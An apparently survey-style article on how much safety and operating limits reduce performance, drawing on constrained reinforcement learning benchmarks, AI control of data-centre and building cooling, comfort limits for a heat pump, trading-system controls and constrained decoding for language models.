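|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (speed limit) | 3,027 | 3,036 | 3,045 | 3,054 |
| Ant (speed limit) | 3,290 | 3,285 | 3,239 | 3,089 |
| PointCircle1 (circling inside a boundary) | 50.8 | 51.0 | 51.2 | 51.4 |
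| CarGoal1 (driving to goals) | 26.2 | 30.1 | 32.2 | 33.3 |
| CarGoal2 (the same with more obstacles) | 3.5 | 5.7 | 9.8 | 12.5 |
| CarButton2 (pressing buttons) | −0.1 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 4.7 |

On the speed-limit tasks, a looser budget hardly changed the return. For Ant, a four-legged walker, the return fell by 6 percent. The best possible return cannot fall when a limit loosens, so the fall must come from training. Moghimi and Ávila Pires observed that the agents tended to exceed the speed limit early, use up the budget and then slow down, and suspect that the change of pace makes the gait unstable.

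On most navigation tasks, the return depended heavily on the budget, because a car that may touch a few hazards can take a more direct route. On CarGoal1, the first few units raised the return most. Increasing the budget from 0 to 5 added about 0.8 to the return per unit, while increasing it from 15 to 25 added about 0.1. Setting the budget to zero on every task would remove almost none of the return on PointCircle1 but nearly all of it on CarButton2.

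CarGoal2 also shows how limits interact. Its cost has three parts, for entering hazards, touching vases and setting vases in motion. Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained an agent with a separate budget for each.

| Budgets (hazards, touching vases, moving vases) | Return | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | −0.3 | 4.3 |
| 25, 0, 0 | 2.4 | 7.4 |
| 0, 25, 0 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| 0, 0, 25 | 6.6 | 7.5 |
| 25, 0, 25 | 13.3 | 19.3 |
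| 15, 15, 15 | 14.2 | 12.5 |
| 25, 25, 25 | 16.4 | 27.9 |

Loosening only the hazard budget added 2.7 to the return, and loosening only the budget for moving vases added 6.9. Loosening both added 13.6, more than the sum of 9.6, because a shortcut past the hazards is of little use to a car that still has to avoid every vase. An operator who tested the limits one at a time would therefore conclude that neither reduced the return very much.

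Three budgets of 15 gave a higher return than budgets of 25, 0 and 25, with about a third less cost. So a zero budget for touching vases also made the results worse, even though the car rarely touched one. Separate budgets of 15 also did better than a single budget of 25, which gave a return of 12.5 and a total cost of 17.2. But separate budgets require somebody to decide how bad it is to touch a vase compared with entering a hazard, whereas a single budget requires only one number from the operator.

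### Against an agent with no limit

All these agents had limits of some kind, so comparing them doesn't show how much a limit reduces performance. CRAX, a benchmark by Tomilin and colleagues, includes an agent that ignores cost. The benchmark runs on graphics hardware at 25 to 180 times the peak speed of Safety Gymnasium, so the team could train each method ten times on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. The budget was an average cost of 25 on every task. The table compares the unlimited agent on the easiest level with the best of seven limited agents that stayed within the budget.

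| Task | Reward (cost) without a limit | Best reward (cost) within the budget | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Push | 64.5 (228) | 64.3 (24) | −0.3% |
| Spider Lift | 16.8 (60) | 16.6 (12) | −1% |
| Point Goal | 36.6 (100) | 34.3 (25) | −6% |
| Point Circle | 127.0 (45) | 114.5 (25) | −10% |
| Reacher Reach | 205.9 (85) | 176.6 (6) | −14% |
| Humanoid Velocity | 5,376 (1,153) | 2,443 (12) | −55% |
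| Humanoid Height | 5,230 (20) | 4,848 (17) | −7% |
| Walker Pathway | 8,262 (15) | 9,137 (16) | +11% |

The changes range from almost nothing to more than half. The largest is on a speed-limit task, where the comparison is between a speed limit and none. This is consistent with the results for HalfCheetah and Ant, which compared one small budget with another, because a few extra seconds of speeding help the agent far less than being allowed to run at full speed throughout.

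In the last two rows the unlimited agent stayed below 25 anyway, so the limit should not have reduced reward. The differences there come from the training methods, and they could be far larger than the table shows. On Walker Pathway, where a walking robot steps around hazards, the FOCOPS method earned 877, about a tenth of what the unlimited agent earned. On Point Push the same method produced the best result in the table, while the plain multiplier method earned only 26.6. Because the table uses the best of seven methods, it also understates how much reward an operator who had to pick one method in advance would lose under the limits.

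The plain multiplier method stayed within the budget in 96 percent of the 24 combinations of task and level, more than any other method, but it earned the highest reward among compliant agents in only two combinations. P3O, which keeps raising a penalty weight while the agent is over budget, earned the highest reward in eight and complied in 71 percent. Its failures were mild, with average costs between 25.2 and 29.0. A fixed penalty of 1 per unit of cost kept the agent within budget in half of the combinations. On the easiest level, that penalty was far too small for Point Push, where the cost stayed at 151, and larger than necessary for Humanoid Velocity, where the cost fell to 1.

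At the hardest level of Spider Lift, a six-legged robot has to walk with four of its feet off the ground. Every agent that stayed within the budget earned a reward of 0.1 or less, while the agent without a risk limit earned 15.6. The agents that stayed within the budget used less than 2 of their 25 units of permitted risk, so their low rewards reflect a failure to learn the task, not the best reward possible within the budget.

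Tomilin and colleagues varied the budget for the multiplier method. Tightening it from 25 to 15 reduced reward by substantially more than loosening it from 25 to 35 increased reward. This is the same pattern as with the water cap.

Ordinary training settings can matter more than the limit. One of them controls how far a single update may change the policy. Reducing it from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the multiplier agent's reward on Point Push from 25 to 81, while the average cost stayed at 25. The unlimited agent earned less than 81, but Tomilin and colleagues did not retune it in the same way. The agent's components can matter too. On Safety Gymnasium's CarGoal1 task, a standard multiplier agent returned 14.8, and one that Moghimi and Ávila Pires built with newer components returned 36.7 under the same kind of limit.

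### When nobody has written the cost down

A budget also assumes that someone can say what counts as a cost. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) trained agents without giving them the cost. People steered the robot by keyboard through 40 runs of each of four Safety Gymnasium tasks without incurring any cost. The agent then learned to earn reward while avoiding states unlike those in the demonstrations.

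Researchers compared each method with an agent that had no limit, measuring how much cost the method removed and how much reward it kept. Dividing the cost removed by the reward lost gives a rough measure of the trade-off.

| Task | Reward (cost) without a limit | Reward (cost) after demonstrations | Cost avoided per point of reward lost | Human reward at zero cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 27.5 (49) | 5.3 (34) | 0.7 | 11.4 |
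| PointCircle2 | 58.8 (392) | 27.1 (29) | 11 | 24.3 |
| CarButton1 | 19.5 (299) | −3.8 (70) | 10 | 14.1 |
| CarPush2 | 1.5 (245) | −0.6 (57) | 89 | 7.5 |

Points of reward mean different things in different tasks, so the ratios of 89 and 0.7 are not comparable. A good ratio also doesn't mean that an agent is useful, since the agents on the last two tasks ended with negative rewards. The human column is more informative. On CarPush2, people earned five times as much reward as the unlimited agent without incurring any cost, so the limit did not have to reduce reward there. Learning the limit from examples made the agents safer, but on three of the four tasks they fell well short of what people had shown was possible.

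Comparisons are cheaper to collect than demonstrations. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, have people say which of two runs they prefer and whether each run is safe. The usual way to turn such answers into costs is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers run 1 to run 2 is

1 / (1 + e^(C₁ − C₂)),

where C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the two runs. Once the costs differ by 5, the chance is already above 99 percent, so the answers hardly reveal whether a bad run was bad or catastrophic. Yet catastrophic runs can dominate the average, because a robot that has hit one obstacle is more likely to hit others. Suppose nine runs cost 10 each and a tenth costs 300. The true average is 39. A model that ranks the runs correctly but puts the tenth at 40 gives an average of 13, and an agent with a budget of 25 would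 appear safe.

As a remedy, Li and colleagues train the model to put the cost of every unsafe run above the threshold by a margin. They prove that this gives the learned costs a heavier tail than the usual method does. The estimated average cost rises, which makes the agent more careful, but the margin doesn't measure how bad the worst runs are.

For other limits, violations are easy to measure but a budget makes little sense. If a joint can bear only a certain force, being gentle later in a run doesn't make up for exceeding that force early on. Milosevic and colleagues handle such limits by making every violation reduce the value of all later rewards. If each violation multiplies later rewards by 0.9, then after three violations they count for about 73 percent as much. The agent therefore has a reason to avoid every violation and no allowance to use up.

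They tested the method on a simulated human body with 90 muscles. At its best, the walking was as realistic as an established method's, and it reached that point after 21 million training steps instead of 90 million. But they prove that the method does not cap the total number of violations. If one run in ten goes badly wrong, the later rewards in that run count for almost nothing after a hundred violations, so a million more violations would barely change the agent's score.

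## What have limits cost in cooling plants and trading systems?

Nearly all the agents in the last section ran in simulators, where researchers can repeat a task with and without a limit. Operators of real plants can rarely do this, because removing the limit could overheat a hall full of computers. Live tests therefore show how well limited systems perform, but give only indirect evidence of how much the limits reduce performance.

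### Google's cooling systems

In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind, built a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres. Human operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out. According to *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016), one group of neural networks learned from sensor records to predict power usage effectiveness, the building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Two more groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the system would not recommend settings that would take the plant outside its operating limits.

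In tests at one live data centre, the system cut the energy used for cooling by 40 percent. The building's overhead, all the energy that doesn't go to the computers, fell by 15 percent, so cooling must have made up about three eighths of that overhead.

The 2018 system acts without waiting for a person. Every five minutes it reads thousands of sensors, predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and picks the one predicted to use the least energy while meeting its safety limits. It also discards any action whose effects it cannot predict with confidence.

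Two systems then check each chosen action. In the cloud, where the AI runs, software compares the action with limits written by the data-centre operators. The control system at the data centre then compares the instruction with its own list of limits before moving any equipment. A fault in the cloud software therefore can't push the plant past a local limit by itself, but neither system can enforce a limit that nobody wrote down. Operators can also switch the AI off at any time, which returns the plant to its ordinary rules.

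Gamble and Gao write that they confined the system to a narrower operating range for safety and reliability. They acknowledge that this gives up some energy savings but don't estimate how much.

Cooling was 12 percent more efficient than before the AI when autonomous control began, and about 30 percent more efficient nine months later. Over the same period, the number of training examples grew from about 12 million to more than 80 million, and Gamble and Gao credit the additional data for the improvement. They still planned to widen the operating range at that point, so the improvement apparently came within the narrow one. An engineer who judged the system in its first month might have blamed the limits for a shortfall caused by a lack of data.

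### Why the gap between 40 and 30 percent is not the cost of the limits

The 2016 system had operating limits too, so its result doesn't show what a system without them would achieve. The ten-percentage-point difference between the two results therefore doesn't measure how much was lost by keeping direct control within a narrow range.

The two percentages also measure different things. The first is the reduction in cooling energy at one site, in tests where staff turned the recommendations on and off. The second is the reduction in kilowatts per ton of cooling, compared with the system's historical performance. A ton here is a rate of heat removal, about 3.5 kilowatts. Suppose a plant uses 0.5 kilowatts per ton to provide 1,000 tons of cooling, or 500 kilowatts. New software lowers the rate to 0.35 and also stops the plant from overcooling, so it provides only 860 tons and uses 301 kilowatts.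 The same software, under the same limits, has achieved a 40 percent reduction by the first measure and a 30 percent reduction by the second.

The starting points may also differ. Operators told Gamble and Gao that the recommendations had taught them better practices, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines. If the operators were already following that advice during the period used as the 2018 baseline, the later system had less waste to remove.

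Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026), a briefing for data-centre operators, warns that reported savings from AI cooling are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another site would save. Google's reported 40 percent saving is still the industry's best-known benchmark.

Researchers disagree about whether Google's data-centre cooling system used reinforcement learning, though the answer does not change what the limits cost. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) does not count it as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it may have been predictive control, in which software predicts the result of each option and takes the best. DeepMind's researchers do call it reinforcement learning. *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) lists the 40 percent result among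 the technique's real applications. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes its algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres. The paper's algorithm also predicts the result of each option and takes the best, but it retrains every day on the outcomes of its own choices.

### Two commercial buildings

Luo and colleagues worked with Trane Technologies, which supplies building controls, and published far more detail than Google had. They ran their system on two chiller plants, one serving a university campus and the other a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes the algorithm chooses 12 settings, such as the chilled water temperature and the number of pumps to run.

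The cooling control system started by listing candidate combinations of settings. With only four values for each continuous setting, there would have been about 10 million combinations, but the building managers' 59 limits on the settings reduced these to about 100,000. This saved computation, which mattered because the system had to decide within a minute.

Ten neural networks then predict each candidate's energy use over the next 15 minutes, along with the highest or lowest value of each of 24 sensor readings that also have limits. The algorithm averages the ten predictions for each reading, adds their standard deviation as a margin for uncertainty, and removes the candidate if the total breaks the limit. (For a lower limit, it subtracts the standard deviation.) It normally picks the remaining candidate with the lowest predicted energy use, again after adding a standard deviation. About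 5 percent of the time, it instead tries a promising but uncertain candidate to learn from it.

Suppose the water leaving the plant may not exceed 45 degrees Fahrenheit, and the algorithm has three candidates:

| Candidate | Predicted peak temperature | With margin | Predicted power | With margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44.0°F | 44.5°F | 410 kW | 420 kW |
| B | 44.6°F | 45.2°F | 390 kW | 400 kW |
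| C | 44.8°F | 44.9°F | 405 kW | 435 kW |

The algorithm removes B, although B's predicted temperature is below 45 degrees, and chooses A, which is predicted to use 20 kilowatts more. If more data cut the uncertainty about B's temperature from 0.6 to 0.3 degrees, B would pass and the plant would save the 20 kilowatts under the same limit. Part of the savings lost to a limit is therefore due to uncertainty about how the plant will respond. Google's system, which also discards uncertain actions, may have improved partly because more data reduced its uncertainty.

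Luo and colleagues considered using penalties for breaking the sensor limits but found it very hard to get penalty values from the building managers. They couldn't guarantee those limits either, so unlike the limits on settings, which always hold, the sensor limits hold only if the system's predictions are right. If no candidate action meets the limits, or if the system breaks a limit by more than a tolerated amount, the building's ordinary rule-based controller takes over, and a person has to switch the AI back on.

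To measure the savings, the researchers alternated daily between the AI and the rule-based controller for about three months at each site. They excluded the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The AI used about 9 percent less energy at one site and 13 percent less at the other. Engineers had tuned the rule-based controllers shortly before the tests, so the savings at a typical plant might be larger.

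The savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy loads. Luo and colleagues suggest that the AI has little to decide when machines are running close to full capacity. The equipment's capacity then reduces the AI's options, just as limits set by an operator do.

### Limits that were too tight

The building managers could easily tell whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every limit in advance. Some limits were complicated. One maximum temperature depended on six other values, some of them measured and some chosen by the managers.

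The first lists contained mistakes. Sometimes the limits contradicted each other and left the algorithm with no candidates. The researchers also compared the AI's decisions with the old controller's and found that the old controller had taken actions the AI would have chosen but was not allowed to take. They worked with Trane to relax those limits by hand.

These are the clearest signs in the experiment that limits wasted energy. The AI predicted that the forbidden actions would work better than the ones it took, and the building had been running with them all along without trouble. But Luo and colleagues don't report the savings before and after each correction. To isolate the effect of any one change, they would have had to run two versions of the system side by side long enough to average out the weather, and three months was too short.

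The AI kept sensor readings within their limits most of the time, at about the same rate as the old controller, so the savings don't seem to have come from breaking limits more often. Some violations came from limits so tight that both controllers broke them. Because the test compared two limited controllers, it can't show what an unlimited one would have saved.

The choice of what to limit can matter as much as the limit's value. The 45-degree maximum applied to a sensor in the shared supply pipe. A chiller's own sensor read 2 degrees higher, so a chiller set to 45 produced water that measured 43 at the shared sensor. The AI learned to set the chiller to 47, which brought the water in the pipe to the 45-degree limit. If the managers had capped the chiller's setting at 45 instead, the plant would have made the water 2 degrees colder than needed.

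### More recent live tests

Algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from working plants, according to the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026). In one of the more substantial recent tests, at a large commercial data centre in China in 2024, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues let an agent control the fans and water valves of cooling units in two server rooms. They had trained it on the plant's past records, without a simulator. Over about 2,000 hours they observed no breach of the temperature limits (*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

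The data centre's operator first let the agent control only 4 of the cooling units in each room, then 6, and finally all 10 or 11. The savings below are reductions in the ratio of the cooling units' energy use to the servers', compared with conventional control.

| Units under the agent's control | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15–18% | 14% |
| 6 | 16% | 16% |
| All | 21% | 20% |

This comes close to a live measurement of a limit's effect. Confining the agent to four units seems to have reduced savings by 3 to 6 percentage points. The comparison is rough because the four-unit tests took place in May, while the tests with all units took place in October and November and lasted only one to two days. However, a separate series of three-hour tests, in which the agent controlled anywhere from one unit to all of them, showed the same trend.

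The temperature limit itself did not change in these tests. It was also a soft limit, since the agent's reward included a charge for each temperature sensor in the cold aisles (the passages that carry cool air to the servers), proportional to

ln(1 + e^(T − ρ)),

where T is the temperature and ρ the threshold. This charge begins before the temperature reaches the threshold. It is 0.13 at two degrees below, 0.69 at the threshold and 2.13 at two degrees above, so the agent had a reason to keep its distance. It did in fact keep the cold aisles well below the operator's maximum. A charge that started later might have saved more energy, but nobody tested one in the live rooms.

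Because commercial data centres do not tolerate safety violations, Zhan and colleagues built a small test room with 22 servers for their riskier experiments. Chervonyi and colleagues report that researchers must negotiate with a plant's operators over how much an agent may explore, and that cautious exploration produces data with little variety. A narrow operating range can therefore reduce performance both by ruling out good actions and by keeping the system from learning how good they are.

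Neither the Google posts nor these experiments include a controlled comparison of the same live system under looser and tighter temperature limits. The best available comparison comes from a simulator.

### The price of the last degree

Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a Brussels house with a heat pump and a comfortable temperature range that was narrower when the family was at home. They compared a soft comfort limit with a supposedly hard one, using predictive control and two reinforcement learning algorithms, SAC and DDPG. They measured discomfort in Kelvin-hours, each equal to one degree outside the range for one hour. The figures are averages over three two-week tests, and those for the soft limit use a penalty weight of 2, the heaviest in the main comparison.

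| Controller | Energy (kWh per m²) | Discomfort (Kelvin-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional controller | 2.50 | 59.1 |
| Predictive control, soft | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| Predictive control, hard | 2.30 | 4.3 |
| SAC, soft | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| SAC, hard | 2.81 | 7.5 |
| DDPG, soft | 2.13 | 14.3 |
| DDPG, hard | 2.76 | 12.7 |

The hard limit raised energy use by 7 percent with predictive control and by about 30 percent with reinforcement learning. The learning agents used about 15 percent less energy than the conventional controller when the limit was soft, but 11 to 13 percent more when it was hard. In both cases they kept the house far more comfortable than the conventional controller did.

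Even the hard versions allowed some discomfort. The house has no cooling, and some runs begin outside the comfortable range, so no controller could have met the limit at every moment. The learning agents' multiplier therefore rose to its ceiling of 100 in every run. In practice, the hard limit was a penalty 50 times as large as the soft one, and the 30 percent figure depends on the ceiling the researchers chose.

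With light penalties, avoiding one Kelvin-hour of discomfort took between 0.1 and 0.6 kilowatt-hours of extra energy for the whole 192-square-metre house. Going from the heaviest soft penalty to the hard limit took about 13 kilowatt-hours per Kelvin-hour avoided with predictive control, 25 with SAC and 75 with DDPG. An operator who can accept a few hours slightly outside the range can avoid most of that extra energy use.

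These figures come from one simulated building with perfect weather forecasts, but results from real houses are beginning to appear. Liebeskind and colleagues cite a field test in an occupied house, where predictive control cut energy use by 18.1 percent and reinforcement learning by 20.9 percent, a difference within the margin of error. They also cite a September 2026 field demonstration by Shi and Jones, in which the user sets a budget of Kelvin-hours. Being able to adjust that budget would make it much easier to measure how much a comfort limit reduces savings in a real building.

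### Limits on trading programs

According to FMSB, trading firms mostly use AI for parts of a larger automated system, such as price forecasting. In one of its examples, a currency dealer uses language models to turn news into trading signals, other models to predict prices and risk, and reinforcement learning to adjust the prices it quotes. Every trade must then pass the firm's gateway controls, which are separate from the AI.

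Suppose a share trades at $50. The price collar, which rejects orders too far from the market price, allows prices between $49 and $51. An order may not exceed 1,000 shares, and the firm's total position may not exceed 10,000. A faulty model submits an order for a million shares at $60, and the collar rejects it. If the model submits the order at $51 instead, the size cap rejects it. If the model splits the purchase into orders of 1,000 shares, the position limit stops it after ten. Whatever the fault, the firm ends up with at most 10,000 shares and pays at most $510,000 for them.

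These three limits cap the firm's exposure at any moment but not its total loss. The same model could buy 10,000 shares at $51, sell them at $49, lose $20,000 and start again. After 50 rounds it would have lost $1 million without breaking any limits. Firms therefore also set risk limits tied to their profits and losses.

Some problems don't show up in any single order. FMSB imagines two dealers whose learning agents quote prices for the same corporate bonds. Both agents might react to the same signal by withdrawing their offers at once, which would make prices jump. Or one agent might push up a price by buying, then treat the rise it caused as a signal to buy more. FMSB recommends additional controls to detect such patterns, and argues that the more autonomy the AI has, the more independent of it these controls should be.

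FMSB gives no figures for the profit that firms lose to gateway controls. If the model in the example correctly predicted a $1 rise in the share price and could have bought 30,000 shares at the current price, the 10,000-share position limit would cost the firm $20,000. On days when the model would buy fewer than 10,000 shares, the limit has no effect. A real estimate would require the firm's records of blocked orders and a judgement of how each would have turned out, including how far a larger order would have moved the price.

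The European Union requires firms to have these controls under a regulation known as RTS 6, which has applied since 2018 and covers algorithmic trading with or without AI. Firms must set price collars, maximum order values and volumes, and a cap on the number of messages they send to a trading venue. They must also have a throttle that disables a strategy after a set number of repeated executions until a person restarts it. This throttle would stop the model that keeps buying high and selling low. Firms must be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. In exceptional circumstances, a firm may still submit an order that its controls have blocked, if its risk managers check the order and a designated person approves it.

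Knight Capital, a large American stock-trading firm, is the best-known example of what a missing control can cost, though its failure involved no AI. On 1 August 2012, the firm started using new order-routing software. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later found that staff had failed to install it on one of eight servers, where incoming orders triggered a disused function. The system made more than four million trades in about 45 minutes while handling 212 customer orders, and Knight lost over $460 million.

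One disaster isn't enough to tell how often such controls save more money than they cost, but the limit Knight needed would have cost it very little, because blocking millions of unintended trades would not have interfered with its normal business. Knight had even set a $2 million position limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but it had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order.

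## What do limits on its output cost a language model?

An operator can check a language model's finished answer, as a trading firm's gateway controls check a finished order. Because the model writes its answer a small piece at a time, the operator can also apply a limit to each piece before the model writes the next one. Operators mainly use such limits to control the form of an answer, usually because other software has to read it. Developers mostly rely on training to limit content such as dangerous advice, which makes some answers less likely but doesn't block them.

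### How a program blocks tokens

A language model writes text in pieces called tokens. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. A program then picks a token, often at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

Constrained decoding limits which tokens a language model can pick next. Suppose a calendar program accepts requests only in JSON, a format that stores data in named fields. Its schema lists the required fields and the kind of value each can hold, and one of those fields is the length of the meeting in minutes. Once the model has written that field's name and a colon, only a digit can come next. The decoding program sets the probability of every non-digit token to zero and rescales the probabilities of the digits, as action masking does with a learning agent's forbidden and allowed actions.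 *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes constrained decoding as the dominant way to enforce a format.

Constrained decoding is a hard limit only on the form of the output. If the user asked for 30 minutes and the model writes 180, the answer still fits the schema. How reliably the limit holds also depends on the decoding program. Geng and colleagues ran several of these programs on an official test suite covering 45 categories of schema rule. XGrammar let through forbidden output in 38 categories. Guidance did so in only one, but it could not process some of the schemas in 25 categories.

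### Valid answers in the wrong proportions

The decoding program checks whether a token could still lead to a valid answer, but not how likely that is. Suppose the model is choosing between two first tokens:

| First token | Model's probability | Chance of a valid ending | Product | Share of valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1% | 0.008 | 7% |
| B | 0.2 | 50% | 0.100 | 93% |

If the operator let the model write freely and discarded every invalid answer, about 93 percent of the remaining answers would begin with B. Constrained decoding blocks neither token, because both can lead to a valid answer. So it still picks A 80 percent of the time, then forces the model into one of the rare valid endings that follow A. Every answer has the right form, but the model would hardly ever have given most of them when writing freely.

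This distortion builds up over a long answer. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) shows that each step where tokens are blocked divides the answer's probability by the share of probability that the permitted tokens held. If that share was half at each of ten steps, the answer becomes about 1,000 times as likely as it was, while an answer with no tokens blocked at any step stays as likely as before.

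Discarding invalid answers avoids the distortion, but in the example it takes about nine attempts to get one valid answer, and a strict format could take millions. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, looked for a way to get the same proportions with less computation. A grammar here is a set of rules for which texts are valid. The correct method is to multiply each token's probability by its chance of leading to a valid ending, as in the table. But nobody can calculate that chance exactly for a real model, because it depends on every possible continuation.

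The ASAp algorithm estimates how likely each permitted token is to lead to a valid answer, using the answers it has already generated. It starts by assuming that every permitted token is certain to do so, which is the same as ordinary constrained decoding. After each answer, it adds up the probability of the tokens it blocked and lowers its estimates accordingly. In the example, its estimates would gradually fall towards 1 percent for A and 50 percent for B.

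Park and colleagues show how bad the distortion can get. They asked a model for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, and without a required format, its answer ended in 1 about 90 percent of the time. They then allowed only 00000 and the five-digit strings that begin with 1. Under constrained decoding, the model started with 0 about half the time, which forced it to produce 00000, and only 30 percent of its answers ended in 1.

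ASAp had mixed results on real programming problems. In 2,000 attempts at one problem, it produced 1,588 correct programs, while ordinary constrained decoding produced 12. On another, ASAp produced 69 and the ordinary method 363. Both methods solved nearly the same set of problems at least once. ASAp can also need thousands of samples before its estimates become useful, according to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), so it is little help to an operator who wants one answer. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model with the blocking switched on and rewards complete answers, which discourages openings that lead to bad answers.

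### The dispute over reasoning

A model can produce outputs in distorted proportions and still answer correctly. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models reason worse when they have to use a required format. The tasks included solving school maths problems, joining the last letters of a list of names, and tracking objects as people swap them.

Instructions could greatly reduce accuracy even when no output was blocked. When Tam and colleagues told models to answer the maths problems in JSON with particular fields, Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy fell from 86.5 to 23.4 percent, GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 76.0 to 49.3, and Llama 3 8B's from 75.1 to 48.9. Gemini 1.5 Flash was unaffected. Some of Claude's drop may have come from formatting errors, which appeared in about 60 percent of its JSON answers, rather than from worse reasoning.

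JSON mode, a setting that makes a model produce JSON, gave the worst results in most of the reasoning tests. On the last-letters task, Llama 3 8B scored about 70 percent in free text but less than 10 percent in JSON mode. GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode put the answer before the reasoning every time on that task, so the reasoning could not help it find the answer.

In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt blamed the losses on the prompts. Kurt works for .txt, a company that sells software for enforcing formats. One prompt for the last-letters task told the model to use "the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or listing the fields. Kurt reran the three tasks on Llama 3 8B with matching prompts for both conditions and found small gains from enforcing the format. Dylan Castillo's *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024) confirmed this result for Llama but not for GPT-4o mini.

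The table gives accuracy in percent, first without enforcement and then with it. Geng and colleagues used the same three tasks, and their row shows the best of the four decoding programs they compared.

| Test | School maths | Last letters | Swapped objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tam and colleagues, GPT-4o mini | 94.6 → 91.7 | 83.1 → 86.1 | 82.9 → 81.8 |
| Kurt, Llama 3 8B | 77.2 → 77.8 | 73.3 → 77.3 | 40.7 → 44.4 |
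| Castillo, Llama 3 8B | 80.0 → 79.5 | 74.0 → 78.0 | 42.7 → 43.9 |
| Castillo, GPT-4o mini, no examples in prompt | 94.3 → 93.5 | 87.3 → 87.3 | 95.1 → 89.8 |
| Castillo, GPT-4o mini, three examples | 93.9 → 93.0 | 92.0 → 93.3 | 92.7 → 65.9 |
| Geng and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 80.1 → 83.8 | 50.7 → 54.0 | 52.6 → 55.9 |

Most of the differences are small in either direction. Kurt's gain on the last-letters task is six more correct answers out of 150. The gains Geng and colleagues found are also modest, and they come from Guidance, whose developers host the benchmark. The exception is GPT-4o mini on swapped objects, where Castillo could not eliminate the difference by improving the prompts.

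Kurt was right that Tam and colleagues' comparison was unfair, but one model's results don't support his broader claim that enforcing a format never hurts.

### Room to think

In the tests by Kurt and by Geng and colleagues, the required format included a field for reasoning. A format that permits only the final answer can hurt performance, and *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) explains why. A language model runs a fixed number of layers for each token, so if it may write only "yes" or "no", it has to answer after a single pass through those layers, however long the problem is.

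A language model limited to a finite list of answers can provably solve only problems that a shallow type of circuit can solve. Unless a widely held belief in computer science is wrong, those problems don't include deciding whether one point in a network of one-way links can be reached from another. Some models can solve this problem if they are allowed to write out their working first. The proof doesn't apply to formats that allow unlimited text, such as JSON with an open-ended reasoning field.

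Their method, CRANE, lets the model write freely until it produces a marker that opens a formula. The decoding program then enforces the grammar until the closing marker. They tested it on maths problems whose answers are formulas. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Method | Correct | Valid formulas | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text, answer only | 27% | 89% | 26 |
| Grammar enforced, answer only | 29% | 99% | 27 |
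| Free text with reasoning | 29% | 82% | 155 |
| CRANE | 38% | 94% | 159 |

The first two rows show that enforcing the grammar did no harm by itself. Across all nine models in the test, it changed scores by between −1 and +5 points. CRANE beat free reasoning by 2 to 10 points and the answer-only grammar by 3 to 18, so most of the loss from an answer-only format comes from leaving out the reasoning. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) also let the model reason freely until it writes a trigger token, and only then enforce the format.

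A format can also supply information. In a second test, where models translated English into formal logic, Llama 3.1 8B scored 32 percent when it reasoned freely and 39 percent under a grammar that let it reason in comments. Without the grammar, only 57 percent of its translations were valid logic. Tam and colleagues found that JSON mode helped Gemini 1.5 Flash choose among 49 possible diagnoses, perhaps because it ruled out answers that weren't on the list. For computer code, *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) finds that well-matched constraints help a 2-billion-parameter model more than a 32-billion-parameter one. Similarly, a correct limit on a trained model's parameters helps most when the model would otherwise make many mistakes.

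### Newer models

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. They tested six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on hard maths, science and logic questions in four formats. Average accuracy was 61.5 percent in free text, 57.3 percent when the prompt asked for a format and 55.7 percent when a program also enforced it. Enforcement lowered accuracy by 1.6 points but raised the share of valid outputs from 56 to 92 percent.

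Three recent closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, did no worse on average when the prompt asked for a particular format. Enforcing JSON didn't hurt the first two either. But when a program enforced XML, another data format, GPT-5.4 nano's maths accuracy fell by 59 points. It often filled the answer field with a placeholder instead of solving the problem. Lee and colleagues suspect that its developers had trained it to work within JSON schemas only.

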